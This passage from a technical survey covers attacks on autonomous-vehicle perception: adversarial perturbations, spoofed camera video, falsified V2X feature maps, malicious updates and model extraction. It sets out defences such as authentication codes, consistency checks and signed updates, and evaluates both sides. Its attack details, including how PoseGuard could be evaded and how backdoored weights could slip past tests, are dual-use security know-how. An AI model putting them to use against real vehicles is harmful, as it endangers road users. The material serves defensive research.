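It is also unclear how much of the PGD result comes from PGD's optimisation, because most of the perturbation was random noise. The stated budget was 1 in the network's normalised numbers, or about 57 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so the changes were not faint. The attack began at a random point within that budget, which changes each number by 0.5 on average. It then took ten steps of 0.01, which can move each number by at most 0.1.

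Size alone doesn't show how much the noise and the gradient steps each contributed, because the steps are aligned and the noise isn't. In the other rows, random noise alone caused a deviation of 0.20 and delay caused 0.07. If such effects add up, they account for nearly two thirds of PGD's 0.42, although the noise in that test may have had a different strength. FGSM moved every number by the full budget in the gradient's direction, but its deviation was only 0.27. A run with the random start and no gradient steps would show what the ten steps contributed.

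Another doubt comes from the published log, where an excerpt from a PGD run lists a budget of 0.3. If the experiment used that budget, the random start would change each number by 0.15 on average, and the gradient steps would make up a larger share of the total change. The experiment shows clearly that running PGD on board can overload a small robot, but it is weak evidence of how far a well-tuned perturbation would steer it.

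### A stop sign in a test car's video

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, consider a thief who wants a car to stop safely so they can steal it or its cargo. Sending commands on the CAN bus would be difficult, because many modern cars shield that bus behind a gateway, and a safe stop requires coordinating the brakes, gears and engine. The car's driver-assistance system can already stop the car safely, so the attacker only has to show it a stop sign.

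The researchers fitted a Kia Niro with a research camera that sent uncompressed video over Ethernet to a computer running experimental driving software. Through that network, they inserted false images in three forms: whole frames, horizontal strips covering less than a tenth of the frame, and patches containing little more than the sign. A standard object detector, MobileNet, recognised the false stop signs and red lights. The researchers used this detector in place of the car's own software, and the Kia did not brake in response. They therefore showed that false images could be inserted into the video and recognised, but only assumed that the car would stop.

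These signs are plainly visible and involve no adversarial perturbation. Peri and Wool assume that an attacker on the network can't capture the current frame, alter it and send it on in time. The attacker can instead copy the previous frame, add a sign to part of it and send that part in place of the matching part of the new frame. This is enough to insert a stop sign, because the sign replaces whatever was there.

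The same assumption would be a serious obstacle to faint perturbations, even universal ones. A perturbation has to be added to a picture's existing pixels, so the attacker would have to send an altered copy of the previous frame, which is 50 milliseconds old at 20 frames a second. Malicious code on the driving computer avoids this problem because it can delay the current frame while it adds the perturbation.

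### Changing the width of every frame

In Peri and Wool's defence, the camera randomly changes the width of each frame by a few pixels. Three random bits per frame select one of eight widths, from 1,922 to 1,936 pixels. The camera sends its pixels row by row, so if an attacker prepares a strip for the wrong width, each row starts slightly out of place and the sign smears diagonally. Its colours change too, because neighbouring pixels on the sensor record different colours. The detector then usually fails to recognise the sign.

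A false whole frame reveals itself by its width. The camera sometimes responds one frame late, so the defence accepts either of the last two requested widths. With b random bits, the chance of catching a single false frame is

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^b}\right)^2$$

For three bits this gives 77%, and the measured rates were 69% to 75%. Failing to detect one false frame matters little, because stopping the car takes at least 2.58 seconds of false video, or 52 frames in a row at 20 frames a second. With three bits, the longest run of undetected frames lasted 0.2 seconds in recordings that the researchers had converted from 5 frames a second to 20.

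The defence works only while the attacker has to guess the width. Peri and Wool acknowledge that someone who can also read the requests sent to the camera could prepare one version of the sign for each width and choose the right one every time. The defence also does not stop code that alters the frame after the computer has received it.

### Would an intruder bother with small perturbations?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that attackers have simpler options than altering street signs, and the same objection applies here. An intruder could insert a visible stop sign into the video, delay the frames or, with access to the right computer, change the steering command directly. On the robot, altering the output needed no gradients and hardly any processing time.

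One reply is that an intruder who can access the camera can't always access the controls. Peri and Wool's argument about the better-protected CAN bus supports this. That explains why an intruder would attack the video, but not why they would keep the changes small. The thief in Peri and Wool's scenario, for example, uses an ordinary picture of a stop sign.

Zhou and colleagues give a better reason for altering pixels. A false acceleration command leaves the emergency brake with a correct view of the road, but a false picture can mislead both the cruise control and the brake if they share a camera. They tested this in simulations that also included a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. The figures are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

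| What the attacker changes | Brake off | Brake on, same camera | Brake on, separate camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 82.6% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Acceleration command | 81.9% | 20.3% | – |

With the brake off, the simpler attack did just as well, so most of the advantage of altering pixels came from misleading the brake. But an attacker with code on the driving computer could instead change the network's distance estimate directly. This would also mislead the brake, which uses the same estimate in this simulator. Zhou and colleagues object that such an attack causes a more obvious jump in the estimate, but they show this with one example and give no success rate. An attacker could presumably avoid the jump by raising the estimate gradually.

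They also replaced the live video with a recording. When the recording closely matched the scene, this caused collisions in 95.1% of simulated runs, but an attacker could hardly arrange such a match on a real road. When they added a driver who intervened 2.5 seconds after the switch, every attack failed. That result depends on the driver noticing the switch at once. openpilot shows its camera picture on a screen, so a driver might notice, but many systems don't show the driver this picture.

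Small perturbations therefore make sense only when an intruder can change the pictures but not the later estimates, and a person or system checks the pictures for visible tampering.

The case for using digital attacks as tests is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an intruder. A developer who computes the worst perturbation within a budget learns how much a change of that size can alter the system's output. Yoon and colleagues present their attack partly as a way to find such worst cases, and *UniAda* describes its attack as a testing method. A closed-loop test also shows whether the tracker, the controller or the brakes correct the error. These tests don't estimate how likely an attack is, and the failures they find may never occur in traffic.

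### Authenticating the camera's data

Detectors that examine the picture itself struggle with small changes. When Peri and Wool tested two of them on a large public driving dataset, they did no better than guessing at spotting an inserted patch. Cryptography avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the picture looks like. The camera and the computer share a secret key k, and the camera sends each frame x with a short code:

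$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, x)$$

Here n is a counter that rises with every frame, and MAC stands for message authentication code. The computer recalculates the code from the frame it received and rejects the frame if the two codes differ. Changing one pixel value by a single step changes the code, so a faint perturbation is as easy to detect as an added stop sign. The counter lets the computer detect old frames that an attacker has recorded and resent.

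*Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) notes that CSI-2, the usual link between an image sensor and its processor, has no protection against substituted video in its standard form. Commercially available adapters can feed the processor video from another source, and it accepts that video as coming from its own camera. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, has since published a Camera Security Framework, aimed mainly at cars. According to Jang, the camera and processor first verify each other's identity, then protect the images with authentication codes. One version uses only these codes, to save computation, while another can also encrypt the video.

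For cameras connected by Ethernet, Peri and Wool suggest an authenticated connection such as TLS, which also secures websites. They call this more comprehensive than their own defence, varying the frame width, but considerably more complex. Varying the frame width works with existing cameras and software, and owners could add it to a finished car.

Authentication protects only the path between the camera and the point where the computer checks the authentication code. It would stop Peri and Wool's false signs, but not a pattern added at the accelerator, or the attack on the Lexus if the malicious software ran after the check. Jang's design, intended for trustworthy photographs and footage, extends the protection by processing pictures in an isolated part of the chip that the main operating system can't read. A driving system would have to run its neural network there too, or check the data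 again just before the network uses it.

The keys also need protection, because an intruder who obtained a car camera's key could attach a valid code to any altered frame. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted the signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and so defeated the makers' systems for proving that a photograph was genuine.

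## False data sent by other vehicles over V2X links

An attacker can also mislead a car by sending it false data, without breaking into it. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) links are radio links between vehicles, roadside equipment and networks. In collaborative perception, vehicles use these links to share what their sensors pick up, so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. The receiving car merges the shared data with its own, including any false data an attacker sends from another vehicle.

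### What vehicles can send one another

Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing. Raw sensor data, such as lidar points, keeps the most information but needs the most bandwidth. Feature maps are smaller and hold a network's features, usually arranged as a bird's-eye view. The smallest option is a list of detected objects with their positions and sizes.

Companies have begun road tests of collaborative perception, but today's V2X messages are simpler than feature maps. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes traditional collaboration between vehicles as sharing simple GPS messages or object locations. The basic safety message used in the United States, for example, gives a vehicle's position, speed and heading. The feature-map attacks that researchers study don't apply to such a message because it contains no pixels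 or features to perturb, but a dishonest sender can still write a false position.

Falsifying the list of objects a vehicle sends doesn't require gradients either. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a false car added to the list appeared in the receiver's results 98.7% of the time. Leaving a real car off the list removed it from the results only 0.3% of the time, because honest vehicles still reported it.

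### What a signature proves

V2X security standards protect messages with access controls and integrity checks such as digital signatures. A valid signature shows that a registered vehicle sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the contents are true. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a vehicle can alter the data before the software puts it in a protected message, so the false message still carries a valid signature.

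Secure hardware in each vehicle could in principle prove that the sender ran unmodified perception software. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use.

### From pixels to features

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, were the first to attack shared feature maps. In their setting, each vehicle i turns its sensor data into a feature map, and the receiver merges all N maps to detect objects:

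$$m_i = F(x_i), \qquad Z = G(m_1, \dots, m_N)$$

An attacking vehicle a sends mₐ + δ instead of its true feature map mₐ. It can compute δ with PGD by treating the feature map as the input image and backpropagating through G. If all the vehicles use the same network, the attacker already has a copy of it, so white-box access is a more natural assumption here than in most attacks on cars.

To add or remove an object at a chosen place, Zhang and colleagues later used a loss that can be written as

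$$J_{\text{add}} = -\sum_{z} \mathrm{IoU}(z, z_t)\,\log(1-\sigma_z), \qquad J_{\text{remove}} = -J_{\text{add}}$$

where z is a box that the receiver's network proposes, σ its confidence, and z_t the chosen place. Suppose a proposed box has an IoU of 0.8 with that place. Raising its confidence from 0.2 to 0.9 raises J_add from 0.18 to 1.84. Boxes elsewhere have an IoU of zero and don't count.

The attacker's influence depends on how the receiver merges the maps. If it averages them, a perturbation counts for a half with two vehicles but only a sixth with six. Tu and colleagues tested this on lidar data from simulated groups of cars, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 on the feature values. They measured average precision, here on a scale up to 100. V2VNet merges the maps with a more elaborate network than simple averaging:

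| Vehicles, one dishonest | V2VNet, no attack | V2VNet, attack | Simple averaging, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 41.8 |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation had no effect. Adding honest vehicles weakened the attack, but a group of six vehicles with one attacker still performed worse than two honest vehicles. Several attackers did more damage than one, especially if they computed their perturbations together. With two attackers among four vehicles, precision fell to 39.0 when the attackers worked separately and 28.3 when they cooperated.

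The attack took one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation. When it started from scratch on each frame, precision with two vehicles fell only to 57.0.

Perturbations transfer less easily from one network to another when they are applied to feature maps rather than images. Vision networks all take the same kinds of pixel values as input, whereas two networks trained in the same way can store the same information in different channels. A perturbation computed on an ordinary surrogate lowered precision only from 82.2 to 81.3. Tu and colleagues then assumed that the attacker could eavesdrop on the victim's messages, and trained the surrogate to produce feature maps resembling those messages. This lowered precision to 72.5, still far above the white-box result.

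### Choosing the object and meeting the deadline

Zhang and colleagues found this attack unrealistic because it caused errors everywhere, with an average of 56 false boxes per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. It also needed every vehicle's data for the current frame, which the attacker doesn't receive in time.

Their own attack prepares each perturbation one scan ahead. The attacker uses the messages for one scan to compute a perturbation, predicts where the target will be in the next scan, and shifts the perturbation to match. If the target is predicted to move two grid cells forward, the whole perturbation moves two cells forward. When the next scan arrives, the attacker can add the finished perturbation at once. The computation took an average of 89 milliseconds on a computer fitted in a car, less than the 100 milliseconds the lidar takes to complete a scan.

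That schedule leaves time for only one gradient step per frame. Cutting PGD to a single step lowered its success rate by 63 percentage points for adding an object and 48 for removing one. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues gave the attack a better starting point. The attacker adds or deletes the object in its own lidar data and starts from the feature map computed from the result. This raised the success rate by 53 points for adding and 8 for removing. Reusing the perturbation from frame to frame helped further.

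In 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, the finished attack added an object in 90.0% of cases and removed one in 99.3%. An addition counted if any detected box overlapped the chosen place at all, which is a lenient test, and a removal counted if no box did. Tu and colleagues' attack, which doesn't aim at a particular place, met the same criteria in 21.7% of cases for addition and 14.0% for removal.

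The team also replayed recordings from three real cars at a test track. The feature attack put a false obstacle in front of a turning car in 92% of frames and hid an approaching car from a merging one in 96%. They used a related attack on shared lidar points to test the effect on driving. Baidu Apollo, an autonomous driving system, stopped for a false car and reported a collision with a hidden one.

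### Moving a real car by half a metre

A false car is easy to detect if an honest vehicle's sensors show that the road there is empty. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) instead shifts a real car's apparent position by at most 0.5 metres per frame. The shifted box still overlaps most of the true one, but the error can grow in later stages of processing. If the sideways shift increases from 0 to 0.5 metres over 0.2 seconds, the car appears to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres per second. The receiving vehicle's tracker may accept this movement, and its prediction software may then predict a lane change.

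The attack, PosePert, first simulates the lidar points that the car would produce in the false position. It converts these points into features, which it made two to three times stronger in the simulated tests so that they would outweigh the genuine data from other vehicles. A small network then makes final corrections. The process takes about 36 milliseconds. As the scene changes, the attacker keeps replanning the shifts for the next few frames.

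On recorded traffic, the attack counted as successful if the shifted car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. It succeeded in 19% to 50% of the scenarios from a simulated dataset, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 50%". The rate depended on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the prediction software. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by real vehicles and roadside units, the attack succeeded in only 7% to 11% of scenarios.

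The team also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA with two connected vehicles, the victim and the attacker. In one test, PosePert shifted a car from the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads, slowing by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second. In the other test, PosePert shifted a stopped car out of the victim's lane. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still driving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, too late to stop.

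The systems attacked in these tests used separate programs for tracking, prediction and control. The study didn't cover driving models that plan directly from sensor data.

### What exists for cameras

Most of this evidence concerns lidar features, although many cars rely mainly on cameras. Tu and colleagues ran one test with camera images, which they presented as relevant to groups of drones. Simulated cameras viewed objects on a table from several sides and measured the distance at every pixel. With two cameras, one of them sending false data, 15 steps of PGD cut average precision from 66.3 to less than 1. This shows that image features are vulnerable too, although the tabletop scenes were very different from roads.

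Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, provide stronger evidence. In their tests, a sender with cameras attacks a car with lidar, and the receiver uses a translation method to combine the two kinds of features. The attack, HetPoison, trains a generator in advance to erase objects from the receiver's results. It takes about 2 milliseconds per frame on a computer designed for robots. The table gives average precision for four translation methods, all with a camera sender:

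| Translation method | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, attack | Real recordings, no attack | Real recordings, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 86.6 | 20.0 | 73.4 | 29.0 |
| UniTrans | 88.2 | 12.8 | 74.4 | 10.2 |
| GenComm | 88.0 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| CodeFilling | 87.6 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

These perturbations can be large, because the budget lets the attacker change each number by at least the size of the receiver's own feature at that point. Random noise within the same budget lowered HEAL's precision only to 74.4, so most of the attack's damage still came from the choice of perturbation.

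On HEAL, the generator also beat a PGD-style attack that used 500 gradients per frame and left precision at 27.7. The gradient was zero for more than 99% of the numbers in the message, so PGD could not use it to determine how to change them. PGD mainly suppressed the grid cells that directly represented an object, but neighbouring cells still indicated that the object was there. The generator changed those cells too.

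CodeFilling was the most robust because it replaces features with entries from a fixed codebook, which limits what a sender can transmit. Even an attacker who could choose any entries lowered its precision only to 68.6 in simulation. Generators trained on other systems barely affected it. By contrast, a generator trained on UniTrans was more effective against HEAL than one trained on HEAL itself.

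In the real recordings, blanking out the sender's message changed average precision by at most 1.1 points. The receiver therefore gained almost nothing from the camera data, yet a false message could make it miss most of the vehicles it would otherwise detect. The receiver's own lidar protected it only partially, since the attack in the HEAL simulation erased 39% of the objects that only the receiver's lidar had seen. Neither study tested a group of cars that all rely on cameras, which might be more or less vulnerable.

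### Consensus between vehicles

Adversarial training works well if engineers know which kind of attack to expect. After such training, V2VNet scored 83.4 in Tu and colleagues' two-vehicle test, slightly more than the original network scored without an attack. Training against one attacker protected less well against several. In a test with four vehicles, three of them attackers, a network trained against one attacker scored 75.3, while a network trained against three scored 88.5.

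Other defences try to identify the dishonest sender. ROBOSAC merges data from a random subset of senders and compares the result with what the receiver detects alone. If the two differ too much, it tries another subset. This method relies on the receiver's own view being correct. LUCIA compares the senders' feature maps and gives less weight to any that differ from the rest, which works best when most senders are honest.

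He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested both against several attackers at once. They used Pretend Benign, an attack that causes errors mainly where the receiver is already uncertain. Their own defence, GLST, combines three comparisons: between whole feature maps, between small areas that matter for detection, and between each sender's spatial pattern and the receiver's. The table gives average precision on simulated lidar data, which was 91 without an attack:

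| Dishonest senders | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 |
| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 |

LUCIA failed once there were two attackers, because their false maps resembled each other and created a false consensus. ROBOSAC did much better against two attackers than against one, which is odd and makes its results hard to interpret. GLST avoids the false consensus partly by using the receiver's own features as a reference, so it relies on those features being genuine. The attackers also worked independently and used a loss that did not account for GLST. A coordinated group that knew about the defence might do better.

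### Checking the geometry

Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), the defence Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks whether vehicles' reports of free space conflict. Each vehicle shares a small map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. If one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is wrong. The receiver then checks the merged detections against these maps, looking for cars detected in areas marked free and for occupied areas where no object was detected.

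CAD flagged the target area in about 83% of the scenarios where a feature attack added an object and 84% of those where one removed an object. It can detect an attack only if at least one honest vehicle sees the target area. In the simulations, which had three to five connected vehicles, maps from honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower on a road with fewer connected vehicles.

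CAD mostly misses half-metre shifts because the false box covers nearly the same ground as the real car. When set to allow false alarms in 5% of honest cases, it flagged only 5% to 13% of PosePert's attacks on recorded traffic, which is little better than chance. LUCIA did no better because it compares whole feature maps, and the attack changes less than 0.04% of the map.

Zhang and colleagues designed PoseGuard to detect PosePert by checking only objects that could affect how the receiving car drives. If the merged result disagrees with the car's own view of such an object, PoseGuard compares the vehicles' features in the small area around it. It detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. On recorded traffic, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 49% to 84% of attacks.

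PoseGuard works mainly because PosePert makes its false features unusually strong. When the attacker left them at normal strength and skipped the final corrections, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks. This weaker attack still moved the car's box close to the chosen position in 42% to 68% of cases. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could therefore usually evade it and still succeed fairly often on single frames, though the study didn't test the weaker attack in traffic.

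### When most senders may be dishonest

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, don't trust even the receiver's own data, since an attacker could interfere with its lidar. Their method, PRBI, uses the previous frame as its reference. To measure the similarity of two frames, it divides the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes. If each frame has ten boxes and nine match, the similarity is 9/(10 + 10 − 9), or 0.82. Similarity averaged about 0.8 for frames without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 for attacked ones.

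PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's merged result against the previous frame. In a random split, each dishonest vehicle roughly halves the chance that a given group contains none. If a share η of the checks is normal, the number of dishonest vehicles is therefore about

$$k \approx \log_2(1/\eta)$$

For example, if one check in eight is normal, the estimate is three. PRBI also records how often each vehicle belongs to a group that passes, and excludes vehicles that never do.

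In tests with five vehicles, PRBI identified every vehicle sending false data, even when there were four of them. It needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. When two vehicles attacked using PGD, PRBI raised V2VNet's average precision from 17.0 to 68.9. This was better than the 56.4 scored by a car that ignored all the others, but below the 80.7 scored without an attack.

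PRBI assumes that the first frame is correct. It also takes longer to settle in larger groups. At ten frames a second, it needs about 100 frames (10 seconds) with 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds) with 20. It would probably also fail to detect a half-metre shift, because the shifted box would usually still match the one in the previous frame.

A car could also ignore data from other vehicles wherever its own sensors see well enough. This would protect it against PosePert, which changes where nearby cars in plain view appear to be. But the car would still need other vehicles' data for areas its sensors can't see, and it couldn't check that data against its own view.

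## Software updates and training pipelines as routes of attack

An over-the-air (OTA) update, which delivers new software or model weights wirelessly, can change every car in a product line at once. An attacker who corrupts the vision model's training can reach just as many cars, because the manufacturer then distributes the damaged model. By contrast, an attacker inside one car can alter only that car's video, and a dishonest V2X sender can mislead only vehicles within radio range.

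Threat models often run four different routes together:

| Route | What the attacker must compromise | What the attacker gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update adds code that alters frames | The maker's update servers or signing keys | Perturbed live video across a fleet | Researchers have run such code on real cars, but delivery by update is only proposed |
| An update replaces the model's weights | The same servers or keys | Wrong outputs without any perturbation | Proposed |
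| A copied update or car reveals the model | One update package or one car | Knowledge for a stronger evasion attack | Researchers have partly analysed a production Tesla |
| Corrupted training data or pretrained weights | Something the developer collects or downloads | A fault inside a genuine release | Shown on research models |

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by whether they require unauthorised access. It classifies poisoning as requiring none, but tampering with a model while someone downloads it as requiring such access. It also classifies perturbation attacks as requiring none, because anyone can send an altered image to an online service, but a digital attacker has to break into a car's system before changing the images it processes. Poisoning may require only placing an object beside the road, if the manufacturer trains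 its model on what its cars record.

### The ENISA–JRC scenarios

Dede, Naydenov and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, describe five hypothetical attacks. They wrote the report for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The ratings are their own judgements:

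| Scenario | Impact | Ease of detection | Spread to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or lane markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
| Intruder changes the planner's input | High | Difficult | High |
| "SHOP" signs corrupt the training data | High | Easy to difficult | Medium |
| Malicious AI firmware from the maker's servers | High to crucial | Medium | High |
| Jammed sensors and false satellite positions | High to crucial | Medium | High |

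In the planner scenario, the intruder gets in over the internet through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. The intruder then makes small changes to the description of the surroundings that the perception software passes to the planner. The perturbation therefore enters after the vision network, in data that no longer looks like a picture. A much cruder example replaces a braking command with an acceleration command, which requires no adversarial perturbation.

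Dede and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the evidence on AI security in autonomous vehicles came from theoretical analysis and from experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings. Their scenarios describe what could follow from a break-in but can't establish how likely one is.

### An update that adds code

Malicious code on the driving computer can carry out the live attacks that Zhou and colleagues demonstrated on a Lexus. An attacker must first get the code onto that computer, and security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent have shown that this can be done remotely. *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports two remote attacks on Tesla cars, carried out in 2016 and 2017, and describes how the researchers reached the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant.

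Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) shows what an intruder could do next. With full control of the Autopilot computer in their own Model S, the researchers replaced the camera's image just before it entered the network that detects rain. The altered image looked almost the same to a person, but it raised the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. This was a harmless digital adversarial attack on a production car's own network.

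The team also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, without using the vision network. They could turn the wheel freely when the car was parked or in adaptive cruise control at high speed. Just after a shift from reverse to drive, the control worked only up to about 8 km/h. An intruder with this much access would rarely need an adversarial perturbation.

In a 2019 statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before the lab reported the steering research. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research.

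These intrusions resulted in code running next to the vision network, as a malicious update would, although none of them was one.

### An update that replaces the model

An attacker who can send updates can also leave the code alone and change only the model's weights. The weights file contains only numbers, so a scan for malicious instructions would find nothing. The file can also be small. A detector in a recent prototype vehicle has 3.2 million weights and takes up 28 megabytes.

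In the firmware scenario from Dede and colleagues, an employee or an intruder in the manufacturer's servers sends out an image-recognition model that misclassifies pedestrians. The cars accept it because the request comes from a legitimate server. The attacker doesn't have to compute perturbations or keep up with live video, since the model makes the error on unaltered images.

A model that can't detect pedestrians would fail any ordinary test, so an attacker would have to swap it in after the maker's tests or bypass them. Its failures would also quickly become obvious on the road. A backdoored model avoids both problems by behaving normally until the trigger appears.

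*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates several attacks on very small AI devices using a standard severity score out of 10. Tampering with a model update scores 7.5, while adversarial examples, model extraction and backdoors each score 4.2. Part of the gap comes from the paper's assumption that an attacker can tamper with updates from a nearby network but needs physical access for the other three attacks. The ranking may therefore not apply to cars, where a backdoor could enter through the manufacturer's own training process.

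### Signatures, separate keys and old versions

Makers protect updates with digital signatures. The maker condenses the update file w into a short number, its hash H(w), and signs the hash with a private key. The vehicle computes the hash of the file it received, w′, and installs the file only if the signature matches:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}(H(w)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{\text{public}}(H(w'), s) = \text{true}$$

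Changing even one weight in a signed model changes its hash, so the signature check fails. The vehicle stores only the public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. An intruder who copies the keys from a car therefore can't sign an altered model, whereas one who obtains the shared secret of an authenticated camera can forge its images.

The private key is the weak point. If the server that sends out updates also holds the key, one break-in is enough to carry out the firmware scenario. Uptane, a framework for securing road vehicle updates, is designed to limit the damage by splitting the signing among several roles. One role signs the hash and size of each file, another signs a list of the files the maker released together, and a third signs a notice saying whether there is anything new. The aim is "compromise resilience", Uptane's term for keeping the harm from any one attack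 as small as possible.

Uptane also uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the files that the maker has released, and the Director repository specifies which of them each vehicle should install. A vehicle that performs the full check rejects any file that doesn't appear identically in both. To introduce a new model, an intruder who controls the Director would also need the keys that sign for the Image repository.

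Vehicles need separate protection against old model versions, because their signatures remain valid. An attacker with a perturbation that works on last year's model but not on this year's could make it useful again by reinstalling last year's genuine model. To prevent this, the vehicle compares version numbers and refuses anything older than what it already has. With this rollback protection, the vehicle can still recover from a failed update by returning to the version it was just running, since that doesn't require accepting an old one from outside.

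A valid signature on a software update, as on a V2X message, doesn't show that the contents are sound. If training introduced a fault into the model, the maker signs that fault along with the rest of the update.

### What the UN regulations require

Two regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) make much of this compulsory in the countries that apply them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity. Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the maker must show that it has a system for managing security risks during development, production and the vehicle's later life. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. The maker must also assess the risks of each vehicle type, including those from suppliers, and test its protections. After the sale, it must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

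An annex lists threats that every maker must consider, including abuse by the maker's own staff, break-ins to its servers, fabricated updates, stolen signing keys, forced downgrades, and parts or software that a supplier designed to enable an attack. For updates, the annex requires secure procedures and protected key storage.

The regulation's annex does not mention training data or neural networks. It lists the copying of software from a vehicle as product piracy, without mentioning that a copied model can help an attacker compute perturbations. The regulation also requires makers to consider "any other relevant risk", so they can't ignore these risks, but they have to identify them themselves.

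UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. According to the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), a vehicle must protect the delivery of updates and check that they are genuine and unaltered. It must restore its functions if an update fails, and install an update only when it has enough power. It must also carry protected software identification numbers that an inspector can read. The software company itemis adds that the manufacturer must assess whether each update changes something that the authority approved. New weights for a steering network could well make such a change, even if the code stays the same.

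In the European Union, the cybersecurity requirements took effect on 6 July 2022 for new vehicle types and on 7 July 2024 for all new registrations, according to a Stellantis presentation (Zastrow, 2021). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists a proposal linked to a new series of amendments to Regulation 156, which governs software updates. These changes may require carmakers to revise their management systems.

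Both regulations apply to road vehicles. A robot arm in a factory or a small delivery robot may receive new weights over the same kind of connection without falling under either.

### What a copied model reveals

Cars on sale contain the trained network, and update packages may contain it too. Anyone who extracts the network from one car learns about every car running the same version. The work on Tesla's Autopilot is the best evidence of how much an attacker can learn this way from a production system.

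Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the Autopilot software was not encrypted at the time. The team studied it and worked out how the system prepares camera pictures, and that one large network does most of the perception work, including lane detection. *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, including members of the same lab, reports that they also found a file describing that network's architecture. They could feed altered pictures to the lane detector and read its output.

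Although both teams had the whole computer, neither could compute gradients, because Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers to make it faster and some layers existed only as compiled code for the graphics chip. The researchers therefore treated the network as a black box and searched by trial and error. Each query in the wiper experiment took at least a second.

Rounding to integers blocks the gradient, but it may not remain an obstacle. Athalye and colleagues defeated defences that blocked the gradient in the same way by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. An attacker who recovered the weights and rebuilt the missing layers could try the same approach.

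The black-box search was still good enough for some attacks. Jing and colleagues found small markings that made the detector report a lane where none existed, then placed matching stickers on a road and misled a Model S that was steering itself. They assumed an attacker who owns the same model of car as the victim and never breaks into the victim's car. Hiding a real lane was much harder. The lab's patches for this were so conspicuous that it judged the detector robust against unobtrusive changes of that kind.

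Recent studies often assume more access than these teams had. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a screen on the back of a car lures the vehicle behind it off its route. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated pairs of routes. The stronger version of the threat model assumes that an attacker can use the victim car's make and model to get the weights of its neural network, or a similar network. The team tested publicly available research models, whose weights are easy to get. The Tesla studies suggest that getting the weights from a closed production system would take far more work.

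Encryption makes a model harder to copy. Uptane allows the Director to encrypt update files, which protects packages intercepted in transit. But the vehicle has to decrypt the model to run it, so an attacker who controls the driving computer may still find it in memory. Copying the model only reveals how it works, so the attacker still needs a physical attack or access to the victim's video feed to exploit it.

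### Training on the fleet's own recordings

Developers improve driving models with recordings from vehicles on the road, especially of situations that the current model handles badly. People can't label all of this video, so a larger model often labels it instead.

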